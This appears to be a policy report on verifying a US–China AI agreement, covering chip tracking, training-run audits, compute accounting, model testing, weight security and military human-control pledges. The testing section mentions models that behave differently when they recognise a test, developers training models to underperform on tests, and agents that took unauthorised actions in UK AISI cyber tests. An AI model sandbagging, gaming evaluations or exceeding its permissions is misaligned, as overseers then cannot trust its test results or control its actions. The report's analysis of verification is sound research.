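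A chip could also report its own location over the internet. A server at a known address sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature made with a secret key. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. A server in Singapore that received a reply within that time could therefore confirm that the chip wasn't in mainland China, which is more than 1,000 kilometres away.

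Checking a chip's location remotely using its cryptographic key reveals only a rough location and needs no visit. Scher and Thiergart expect this method to take two to four years to develop, mainly because existing chips may not protect their keys well enough. Someone who extracted a chip's key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a chip in Shenzhen. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying such methods on exports before a larger agreement depends on them.

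### The chips nobody counted

Inspectors who count declared chips can discover that some have gone missing, but not that others were never declared. Millions of AI chips were already in use before anyone proposed a chip registry, and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record of where those chips are.

Smuggling widens the gap. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for one cluster of 10,000 chips at the low end and fourteen at the middle estimate. Owners of smuggled chips also have a reason to hide them even if they aren't breaking an AI agreement, so the United States might have to offer them an amnesty to get an honest declaration.

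China's own chips raise a different problem because no American company has sales records for them. Estimates of their output also vary. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. If it did, a state could assemble a secret cluster of 10,000 chips by hiding less than 2 percent of a year's production. A factory could hide them by recording them as defective.

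To catch that, inspectors would need to follow chips from the factory to their destruction. Baker and colleagues propose checking the location and owner of random samples throughout the chips' lives. Scher and Thiergart add inspections of the factories, with cameras, inventory audits and interviews. They also suggest tracking the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. That would help less in China, where SMIC already makes advanced chips for Huawei without those machines.

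The United States would face the same questions. It has millions of AI chips, so 10,000 missing ones would be less than 1 percent of the total. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to believe an American company's account of where they went.

### Checking what the chips did

Once the inspectors have located the chips, they have to find out whether anyone used them for a forbidden training run. Much of the later work builds on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a language model from DeepMind. It works roughly like this:

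1. Software built into each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The fingerprint is a short number that identifies the weights without revealing them.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, with the code, the data, the settings and copies of the weights saved at intervals.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and read their fingerprints.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to produce a training record that leads to those weights.
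5. Inspectors re-run a few random stretches of the record. They load one saved copy of the weights, train it on the recorded data and see whether they arrive at the next saved copy.

The inspectors don't need to look at many chips. If a share f of the chips took part in a secret run, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 10 percent of a data centre's chips took part in a large training run, inspectors who sampled 29 chips at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that did. If only 1 percent took part, they would need to sample about 300 for the same chance. The required sample size is nearly the same for a data centre with 20,000 chips as for one with 200,000.

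Partial re-runs need little computing for the same reason. Suppose a developer divides its record into 1,000 stretches and has invented 50 of them to cover up other work. Inspectors who re-ran 60 stretches chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one invented stretch, using 6 percent of the original computing.

However, an invented stretch of training might pass the test. Re-runs reproduce a result only approximately, and researchers have found ways to fake training steps. Other researchers have designed tests against such fakes, but Baker and colleagues still list the problem as unsolved. A developer might also split one large run into several small ones that each stay under the cap, so inspectors would have to check whether one run starts with the final weights of another.

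The record contains nearly everything a rival would want to steal, so Baker and colleagues propose re-running it in a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and secure the machines so that the developer couldn't rig the test. The developer's government would control the doors and cables so that little more than a yes or a no could leave the building. It might also have to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

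Differences between the two countries' chips also make checking harder. American inspectors checking a run on Huawei chips would rather not rely on Huawei chips for the test. Simulating those chips on other hardware could take around 10,000 times as much computing, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. The developer could instead convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips, but the results would only roughly match those of the original run.

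### Adding up the hours

Even a genuine training record doesn't show that the chips were used for nothing else. Inspectors have to add up the verified work and compare it with what the chips could have done, a method known as compute accounting.

The data centre with 40,000 H100s from the earlier example can perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If inspectors could account for 80 percent of that, the remaining 20 percent would be enough for a secret run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the cap. To rule out a breach, they would have to account for all but 8 percent, or all but 0.8 percent under the draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

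Normal engineering practices make limits on training runs hard to check. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and recompute them later. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that needs 10²⁵ FLOP without recomputation and 1.5 × 10²⁵ with it. A developer could claim to be recomputing results, store them instead, and use the spare 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. Baker and colleagues would look for signs of this in the speed of the declared work and the power the chips use, but such measurements have a margin of error, so their method suits a high cap better than a low one.

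A state could avoid much of this accounting by making its chips unsuitable for a large training run. Such a run requires thousands of chips to exchange updates to the model's weights, while a finished model can answer users on a small group of chips. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of about 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups.

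If each group of chips could send only 10 megabytes a second, that would be plenty for text but too slow for ordinary training. For a model with 500 billion parameters, one full set of corrections, at two bytes per parameter, is a terabyte and would take about 28 hours to send. The groups could exchange corrections only about 78 times in 90 days, far fewer than ordinary training needs. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this could be ready in under a year.

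The limit would also block some permitted uses, such as generating video. It may not stay effective, because researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. If a developer could compress the corrections a hundredfold, the groups could exchange them nearly 8,000 times in 90 days. That might be enough if each group could train by itself for many steps between exchanges.

### Six layers of checking

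Baker and colleagues group the available tools into six layers. Three of them are technical and three rely on people. They describe research problems rather than dates, so the development times in this table are Scher and Thiergart's estimates for the closest equivalents:

| Layer | What inspectors could learn | Estimated time to develop |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | In principle, the code, model and data on each chip, though the system should release only a verdict | 1–4 years |
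| Devices that read traffic between chips | The data that chips exchange, unless encryption hides it | 2–5 years |
| Sensors for power and heat, combined with partial re-runs | How hard the chips worked and whether the declared work explains it | 1–3 years for sensors, 1–5 for re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Whatever an employee knows and dares to report | Under 1 year |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between their accounts | Under 1 year |
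| National intelligence | Whatever spies, intercepted messages, payments and satellite images reveal | Under 1 year |

Scher and Thiergart have little confidence in most of these estimates. They also assume as much political will as the United States had after the 11 September 2001 attacks, a level neither government has shown on AI. The chance of success is hardest to estimate for the methods that could start soonest.

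Many chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could sign a certificate for every job the chip performs. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy software group.

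A state that owns the chips can take them apart in its own laboratory, though, and hardware security has a discouraging record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's versions of such technology. Nvidia didn't design the H100's confidential computing to withstand advanced physical attacks. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws in chips they have sold, and by Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

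Devices outside the chip avoid part of this problem, because engineers can design them for security instead of speed and attach them to existing chips. A network tap copies a sample of the traffic between chips so that inspectors can compare it with the declared work. To capture all of the traffic, engineers would have to redesign networking equipment, some of which comes in the same package as the AI chip. Power sensors are simpler, but a developer might disguise training as answering users by running it about 20 percent more slowly. Precise checks could require making and installing millions of devices, one for every chip.

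Scher and Thiergart describe a way to make power readings harder to fake. Inspectors would first read the code while the chips did permitted work, and record the pattern of power use. After that, they would compare new readings with the recorded pattern and ask to see the code again only if the two differed. The inspectors would still need to see some very sensitive code, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that they could live on site for a time with limited contact with home.

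A violation is difficult to keep secret among the many people who work on a large model. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff, and Google named 1,254 for its first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues propose letting employees see parts of their employer's declaration in confidence, meet inspectors regularly in person and collect rewards for reporting a breach. Scher and Thiergart would add a guarantee of asylum.

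A Chinese engineer may not believe an official promise to protect whistleblowers, given how China has treated people who warned about epidemics. An American engineer could be prosecuted for revealing classified work. Regular interviews with all employees might therefore be more useful than waiting for someone to volunteer information, since attending a scheduled interview draws no attention. But well-prepared employees can lie in interviews, and a small, loyal team can keep its false account consistent.

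### Who would trust the equipment?

A monitoring device in a rival's data centre could also be used to spy on the data centre or switch it off. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China is unlikely to welcome a device openly meant to monitor it if it is this suspicious of a product it buys.

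The inspecting state has the opposite worry, that its rival will tamper with the device. To address both worries, Baker and colleagues suggest that the two governments could agree on one simple, public design, oversee its manufacture together and use the same device in both countries. They could take apart a random sample and keep the rest disconnected from the internet. Tamper-evident seals would show whether anyone had opened a device between inspections.

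Another approach is to depend less on trusted electronics. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording evidence of everything that enters and leaves a cluster, without a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints would be raw evidence, so inspectors would still need other methods to judge whether the work broke a rule.

Engineers began building such systems only recently. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the British company's pilot, which combines network taps on a rack of H200 chips with a method for checking that answers came from the declared model. Another company, Lucid Computing, has equipped racks of H100s so that a government-funded team can try to defeat the monitoring. That team controls the test plan and publishes its failures as well as its successes, as it should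 for a tool that rivals are meant to trust.

Amodo reports no test results from either project, and it has an interest in the field's success. A few racks are also very different from a 40,000-chip data centre controlled by a hostile government. Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 for secure monitoring hardware and a further $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. A state that wanted to cheat could easily spend more than that on chips.

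### A hidden cluster

Suppose a state puts 10,000 undeclared H100-class chips in an old factory and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is three times the cap and more than the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train GPT-4. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $300 million. Including cooling, the site would draw roughly 15 megawatts, about as much as 14,000 American homes.

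Monitoring equipment at declared sites would not detect work done entirely at undeclared ones. The fingerprinting paper does not cover undeclared compute.

Baker and colleagues' technical solution is a lock that would stop a chip from working unless it regularly received a new licence. Inspectors would issue licences only for declared chips, so a hidden cluster of locked chips would soon be useless. But chips smuggled in before the agreement have no such lock, and a state that makes its own chips could leave it out. A lock also gives whoever issues the licences power over another country's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspected state could issue its own licences while inspectors counted them, so that a rival couldn't disable its chips by withholding licences.

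Satellites would be of limited help. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres in the world that can draw more than 10 megawatts, and many factories use as much power. Infrared images can show that a building stays equally warm day and night, but not what kind of computer is inside. A state could also generate the power on site so that nothing unusual appeared on the grid. Scher and Thiergart think looking for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, but a 10,000-chip site is well below that threshold.

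The state could also hide the building itself. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could run even 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, though only under demanding conditions. Heat would rarely reveal the site except in shallow or calm water. The site would be easiest to detect during construction, because few companies make suitable pressure vessels, and the ships that lay power cables broadcast their positions. An underground site, perhaps in a mine, would be easier to maintain and to disguise during construction, but possibly easier to find afterwards.

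The remaining ways to detect a secret training run are people who know about it and intelligence agencies. People must buy the chips, wire the building and train the model, which takes much longer than the 90-day run. If 200 people knew about the project and each had an independent 1-in-400 chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would be 39 percent. With 50 people, it would be 12 percent. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may shrink these teams as it takes over more of the engineering.

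In an earlier calculation, each of the six layers had a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, for a combined chance of 47 percent. That is above the 38 percent needed to deter a cheat at L = 100. But if the three technical layers can't detect the hidden cluster, the combined chance from the other three is only 27 percent. A rational cheat will choose the route with the least risk, so the chance to compare with the 38 percent threshold is 27 percent, which is too low to deter.

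Tracking chips from the factory could close the gap. If that had a 25 percent chance of exposing the missing 10,000, the total would rise to 45 percent. All these percentages are invented, but they suggest where to spend money first. A government preparing for an agreement would do better to start counting new chips now than to wait for a perfect monitoring device. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and finds that many measures recur, so counting chips would probably be useful whichever proposal the governments chose.

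### Ten small sites instead of one

The state could make the cluster harder to find by splitting it into ten sites of 1,000 chips. Each would draw about 1.5 megawatts, and thousands of ordinary data centres use that much. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model's weights over long distances, which slows training, but Google has already trained models across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting a run of 100,000 chips over 20 sites might cost 30 percent more. If splitting lengthened the 90-day run by the same percentage, it would take 117 days, a delay that a determined state would probably accept.

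Inspectors couldn't safely ignore small data centres. Under the draft halt agreement's threshold of 16 H100s, a cheat with 10,000 chips would have to spread them over 625 clusters. Such a low threshold would make cheating much harder, but it would also bring universities and small companies under inspection.

The same number of chips must go missing even if the cluster is split, so a good count at the factory would be just as likely to reveal the loss. Splitting also requires ten buildings, ten sets of technicians and long-distance traffic that an intelligence agency might intercept. If each site had a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 40 percent.

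## Checking rules on research, safeguards and release

A government could find every one of its rival's chips and still not know whether the rival had tested its latest model, guarded it against thieves or was about to publish it. Each of these promises needs evidence of its own:

| Promise | What would show a breach | Who could see it | How a state might hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No research on cheaper ways to train general-purpose models | Notes, code, or an unfamiliar method in a permitted training run | Colleagues, interviewers, spies | Give the work to a few people with ordinary computers |
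| Test every large model before release | A missing test record, or a released model that differs from the tested one | Inspectors with access to both | Test a weaker version |
| Keep safeguards on | The model helps with a forbidden request | Any user, if the model is public | Remove safeguards only for the army or for internal use |
| Secure the weights | A stolen copy, or weak defences | The thief, and sometimes the victim | Keep quiet about the theft |
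| Don't publish dangerous weights | The files on the internet | Anyone | Call it a leak |

### Research leaves few traces

A researcher who wants to try a new training method can start with a small model, say one with 100 million parameters, and train it on two billion tokens of text. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the run takes

6 × 10⁸ × (2 × 10⁹) = 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

One H100 chip can finish a small experimental training run in 50 minutes. The draft agreement to halt progress towards superintelligence would let anyone do a run 8,000 times larger without permission. Even an inspector in the room could fail to tell the experiment from a student training a model to read X-rays, who might use the same chip and much of the same code. The experiment's result may be a few lines of code that the researcher can remember.

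Scher and colleagues, who wrote the draft, think a determined intelligence agency would probably notice a large project. But they admit that a search for alternatives to current methods might need only a few people and ordinary hardware.

Their draft therefore provides for monitoring people as well as machines. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned research, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose projects come close to it. Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take about 23 teams doing two interviews a day each, which governments could easily afford.

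The interviews might not reveal much, because the draft lets the researcher's own government oversee them to prevent misconduct by the interviewers. A researcher is unlikely to report a secret government project with an official from that government in the room.

Changes in researchers' behaviour can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to warn him about a bomb. Under a research ban, everyone would stop publishing, so silence would no longer be a clue. But it would still look suspicious if thirty well-known researchers changed jobs in the same month and none would describe their new work. Scher and colleagues point to a centre founded in 1994 that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research. A similar scheme for AI researchers would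 make them easier to keep track of and less tempted to sell their skills.

A new training method is of limited use until somebody trains a large model with it. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar method in a medium-sized run would have evidence of banned research. But a state could collect new methods for years without using them in any run that inspectors see. If it then left the agreement, it would need less time and fewer chips to get ahead.

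The draft also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours. But the governing council must agree to each inspection, so the United States or China could block one of its own laboratory.

AI agents might make some research easier to check, because they run on chips and their work can be logged. Inspectors could sample those logs much as they would sample training records, although a model's use is harder to check than its training. Scher and Thiergart suggest training models to refuse to help break an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, given a few years of work. However, a state that holds the weights could retrain the models to comply.

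### How a cap on compute wears away

If a research ban fails, or nobody agrees to one, better methods gradually weaken any cap on training compute. If a result needs C FLOP today and efficiency improves r times a year, then

compute needed after t years = C / rᵗ.

A result that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years if efficiency improved threefold each year, and about 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP if it improved sixfold each year.

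The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent interval was 5 to 14 months, or yearly gains of 5.3 to 1.8 times. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the yearly gain was about fourfold. A sixfold gain is a little above the study's range, but progress may have sped up since, particularly if AI is now doing some of the research.

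The effect on inspectors is easier to see in chips. This table shows how many H100s, running for 90 days at the speed assumed earlier, would match what a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Today | In two years | In four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3,200 | 990 | 310 |
| 3 times | 3,200 | 360 | 40 |
| 6 times | 3,200 | 90 | 2 or 3 |

At a threefold gain, the number falls to 16 in just under five years, and at a sixfold gain, in three years. The draft agreement lets no one keep more than 16 chips outside supervised sites. These are simple extrapolations, and the gains may be smaller for small runs because some methods help only at a very large scale.

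A treaty could lower the cap on a schedule, but the draft makes this difficult because any lasting reduction needs the approval of both governments. Negotiators could instead have the cap fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to hold it. But each reduction would bring more people under inspection. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they don't think governments should monitor those even if they could.

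China's draft export controls on AI, published in October 2026, set thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP and two trillion parameters and also cover models that rank among the world's top ten, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). A ranking adjusts automatically as models improve, but a model that falls out of the top ten is no less dangerous than it was before.

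A rule could instead depend on what a model can do. Better methods would not weaken such a rule, but somebody would have to test the model, and the rival would have to believe the result.

### Testing a model without handing it over

Neither government would send its best model to the other for testing, but private computation, such as the confidential computing described earlier, can allow testing without handing the model over. The other side sees only the result, with proof that the right program ran on the right data, according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security.

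A test of an American model for China might go like this:

1. The two governments agree on a test, a danger level and the program that will run the test.
2. The American developer records a fingerprint of the model's weights, like the one in the scheme for checking training runs.
3. The developer brings the encrypted weights to a neutral site, and the Chinese testers bring their encrypted questions.
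4. A chip with confidential computing decrypts both inside protected memory and runs only the agreed program.
5. The machine releases a score, or just "above" or "below", along with the fingerprint of the model it tested.
6. Later, inspectors check that the model serving customers has the same fingerprint.

A government might still break the chip's security, so guards would have to protect the machine as well. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes running such computations in a data centre that both sides have verified, like the guarded centre for re-running training records. Building one would take time, but the two countries could use it for many checks.

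The last step matters because a developer could test one model and sell another. Amodo's list of checkable claims includes one that the model running on a given set of chips has passed certain tests, even if only the company's own researchers use that model. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording the traffic in a data centre and comparing random samples with what the approved model would have produced. By the same calculation as for sampling chips, about 300 random samples would give a 95 percent chance of catching a developer that used a different model for 1 percent of its answers.

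A matching fingerprint doesn't show whether a different model is running on undeclared chips. Frequent updates are a more ordinary problem, because changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. The two governments would need to decide which updates require a new test. They would also need to specify which tools the model could use, because the same weights can do more with a web browser and a code editor than without them.

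So far, governments have mostly run such tests with friendly governments. Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and a pilot by an international network of AI safety institutes that used testing software from Britain and Singapore. Britain and the United States also tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, but they didn't need China's help because Moonshot had published the weights. Even the exchange of testing practices that Treasury Secretary Bessent expects would fall well short of the United States and China testing each other's models. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the arrangements made in September include no means of verification.

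A first attempt at verification could follow a Cold War precedent. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990. The United States and China could similarly practise verification on old AI models that hold few remaining secrets, and find out whether the equipment works before they have to rely on it.

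### What a passed test leaves open

A model may be able to do more than testers get it to do. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10 percent, testers would have had a 90 percent chance of missing the ability with one attempt and a 35 percent chance with ten. They would have needed 29 attempts to bring that chance below 5 percent. A user with better instructions or tools might also succeed more often than the testers did.

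A test can therefore prove that a model is above the danger level, but not that it is below. A developer who wants to pass could get a low score by giving the testers a version with poor tools, or by training the model to do badly on certain questions.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Dong points out. This can make results unreliable even if nobody intends it. It can also be deliberate, as when Volkswagen gave its diesel cars software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. American researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to keep checking a model during ordinary use, and Dong argues that verification should be continuous instead of ending with one certificate. Inspectors would then see much more of what customers do, including things that a company has promised to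 keep private.

The most important tests are the hardest to share. Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires questions that reveal what the testers know about such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues add that a good measure of a dangerous ability also helps anyone trying to build that ability into a model, because it shows whether they are making progress.

Encrypting the questions would help, and Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations that this is possible. But a developer whose model failed a secret test couldn't tell whether the questions were fair, or whether some were designed to extract company secrets. A third party could inspect the questions, if the two governments could find one that both trusted with them. The governments might also start with less sensitive tests, such as whether a model tries to evade human control. Dong writes that in August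 2026 UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents using Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber tests. Both governments have reason to want a reliable test for such behaviour, and it would reveal much less about weapons.

### Safeguards and stolen weights

Outsiders can check the safeguards of a public model by using it. Public tests revealed the large drops in the refusal rates of Tencent's and ByteDance's models, without an inspector visiting either company. A government could have its experts send an agreed set of forbidden requests to its rival's models every week.

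This works only for models the experts can reach. Dong complains that Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected institutions, and that access follows political alliances more than safety records. A company may also run a version without safeguards for its own researchers or for the armed forces, and a rival probably most wants to know about that version. Dong suggests keeping tamper-resistant records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Scher and Thiergart note that monitoring a model's use requires knowing about every copy. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving a data centre and then watching that data centre closely.

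A rule on safeguards therefore depends on a rule on security, which is hard to verify. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The rival government that wants proof of good security is also one of the most likely thieves, and a detailed account of the defences would help it break in. Bucknall and colleagues suggest common security standards and a third party to confirm, without seeing the weights, that a company meets them. Their proposal is partly modelled on nuclear inspections.

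A limit on how fast data can leave the building would be a safer thing to show an inspector. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Copying it at 10 megabytes a second would take more than two days, which leaves some time to notice the theft. But a busy data centre might need to send its customers 200 megabytes a second, and at that speed a thief would need less than three hours. The limit works best for models with few users, such as those a company hasn't released yet.

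### Weights that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, the rival can download them and test the model the same day. But by then thousands of other people may have copies on computers in many countries, and the company cannot delete or repair those copies.

Detecting a release may take only minutes, but no response can undo it. Although a government could still punish the company, warn hospitals or speed up the repair of software flaws, preventing the harm requires stopping the release beforehand.

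China has begun to build a system that could do this. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. On 16 October the government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies must start registering exports of these technologies immediately, before the list becomes final. No earlier revision had required this. In ChinaTalk's view, Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

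Twenty-three of the 40 technologies concern AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. They include the weights of models above certain thresholds, and the Commerce Ministry cited the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure as one reason for the controls. But open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and other exports involving open-source AI could get automatic licences. The rules might therefore do little to stop the next Kimi from appearing online. Public consultation ended on 15 November, and much of their effect will depend on how officials apply the final version.

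Even so, the proposal matters for a future agreement. If China promised to stop companies from publishing models above an agreed danger level, a licensing system would give it the legal means to do so, and Americans could see whether such models were published.

Governments might not be able to tell who was responsible for a release that broke the rules. In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone leaked the weights on a public forum. If the weights of a powerful Chinese model appeared online, the US government would have to work out whether the Chinese government had allowed the release, a company had disobeyed the rules, or someone had stolen the weights.

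### Would a rival believe a domestic audit?

Both countries already require, or plan to require, developers to produce some of the evidence that a rival would want. Using it would be cheaper and less intrusive than creating a new inspectorate. But the evidence is thin, and neither government has much reason to trust the other's evidence.

China makes developers register public AI products and pass a security assessment before launch. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*, describes obstacles within that system. Several agencies share responsibility, and some lack technical skill. Many of the best experts work in private institutes that can't demand access to a company's most advanced models. The government has sent officials into Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of such models, but it has no central body for AI safety.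 An American official who received a Chinese assessment might not know which agency had checked what, or how well.

In the United States, according to Delo, no federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits companies to find and fix safety problems but not to report them to regulators, and it sets no reporting deadlines. It seems to leave most safety testing to the companies. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for UK AISI. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. The outside audits that Illinois plans would add some evidence, but the auditors would have no duty to produce evidence that convinces Beijing.

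An evaluator who works inside an AI company all year would see more than an annual auditor, because they could watch tests as they happened and notice if someone left a bad result out of the report. Scher and colleagues mention that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. Chinese officials would still question whether a US evaluator was independent of whoever paid them, and American officials would question whether a Chinese evaluator could embarrass the Party without being punished.

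Dong describes this mutual distrust well. Beijing sees a testing system built around American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. A Chinese safety pledge without outside checks does little to reassure Washington, even if it is sincere. Better domestic laws alone wouldn't change either view.

*Local detours on a narrow path*, a forum post on how AI treaties might fail in China, doubts that Chinese regulators have the independence to enforce one. But it notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. A similar compromise for AI could have domestic auditors run most of the tests and foreign or joint inspectors repeat a small random sample of them. The foreign inspectors wouldn't need to trust the auditors if they had enough access to catch them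 lying.

As an even less intrusive first step, each government could give the other a cryptographic fingerprint of every pre-release test report on the day its auditors finished it. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the model. If the model later caused an accident abroad, the other government could ask for the report and use the fingerprint to check that nobody had changed it. This wouldn't show that the auditors had been honest, but they would have had to write the report before they knew what would go wrong.

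## Human control of military AI: what was promised and what can be checked

The United States and China have reportedly promised twice that people will make military decisions, first about nuclear weapons in 2024 and then about military operations in general in 2026. Inspectors have much less to examine here than when they compare a test report with the model it describes, because the decision is made in someone's head, usually in a secret building and sometimes within seconds.

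### Two promises, word for word

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House summary, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary includes the same point. Both presidents also wanted their countries to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", a phrase open to wide interpretation.

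The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use one. It leaves both armed forces free to let AI watch for missiles, propose targets or pass on the order. It isn't legally binding, and neither government described a way to check compliance. But both put it in writing, so either can cite it to the other.

The Shenzhen promise is broader and much less certain. It comes from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who described it on the television channel CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi. The Straits Times quotes him putting it in three ways, with "SI" standing for AI:

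- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. A drone that independently picks out one truck would break the rule about "any military decisions" but not the other two. The rule about "major military actions" seems to require a person throughout a large attack, while the rule about launching an operation requires a person only at the start.

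VOA reports that no written statement from the meeting contains any of the three. According to the Czech news site Centrum.cz, the Chinese account mentions human control only in general terms and includes no limits on military systems. Xi had already used the phrase "human control" in September, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), so its reappearance in Shenzhen is weak evidence of a new military agreement.

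So far, the only public account of this conversation about warfare comes from Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, though Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

### Four meanings of human control

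"Human control" can mean that a person starts an operation, approves each target, can stop the system, or understands what the system recommends and why. An armed force can have one of these without the others.

In June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine. People chose the target country and the timing, but nobody could stop the program once it was out. It spread by itself to companies around the world, including the Danish shipping group Maersk. An American government estimate put the damage at about $10 billion.

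Approving each target is more demanding. In its campaign against Iran, the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. A large staff working in parallel could spend much longer than that on each target, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. Centrum.cz asks whether the Shenzhen understanding would require a commander to confirm every strike or only to approve the whole operation. Under Bessent's wording, which refers to launching operations, approving the whole operation would be enough.

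China has emphasized the ability to stop a weapon. Its 2022 paper for the UN weapons talks in Geneva listed the features of an autonomous weapon that China would consider unacceptable, and one was that nobody could end the attack once it had begun. Few armed forces want such a weapon, so a ban based on this definition would restrict them very little. An off switch also doesn't work if the enemy has jammed the radio link.

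Whether operators understand what a system is doing is the hardest part of human control to establish. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had wrongly classified the jet as an incoming missile. People had switched the system on, and the crew could have held fire, but they didn't know the classification was wrong. They had about a minute to decide, and an American defence advisory board later found that operators were trained to trust the software.

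### What counts as a "major military action"?

Bessent didn't define "major". Four cases show how much depends on the definition, and on which kind of control a promise requires:

| Case | Does a person start it? | Approve each target? | Can a person stop it? | Understand what it is doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
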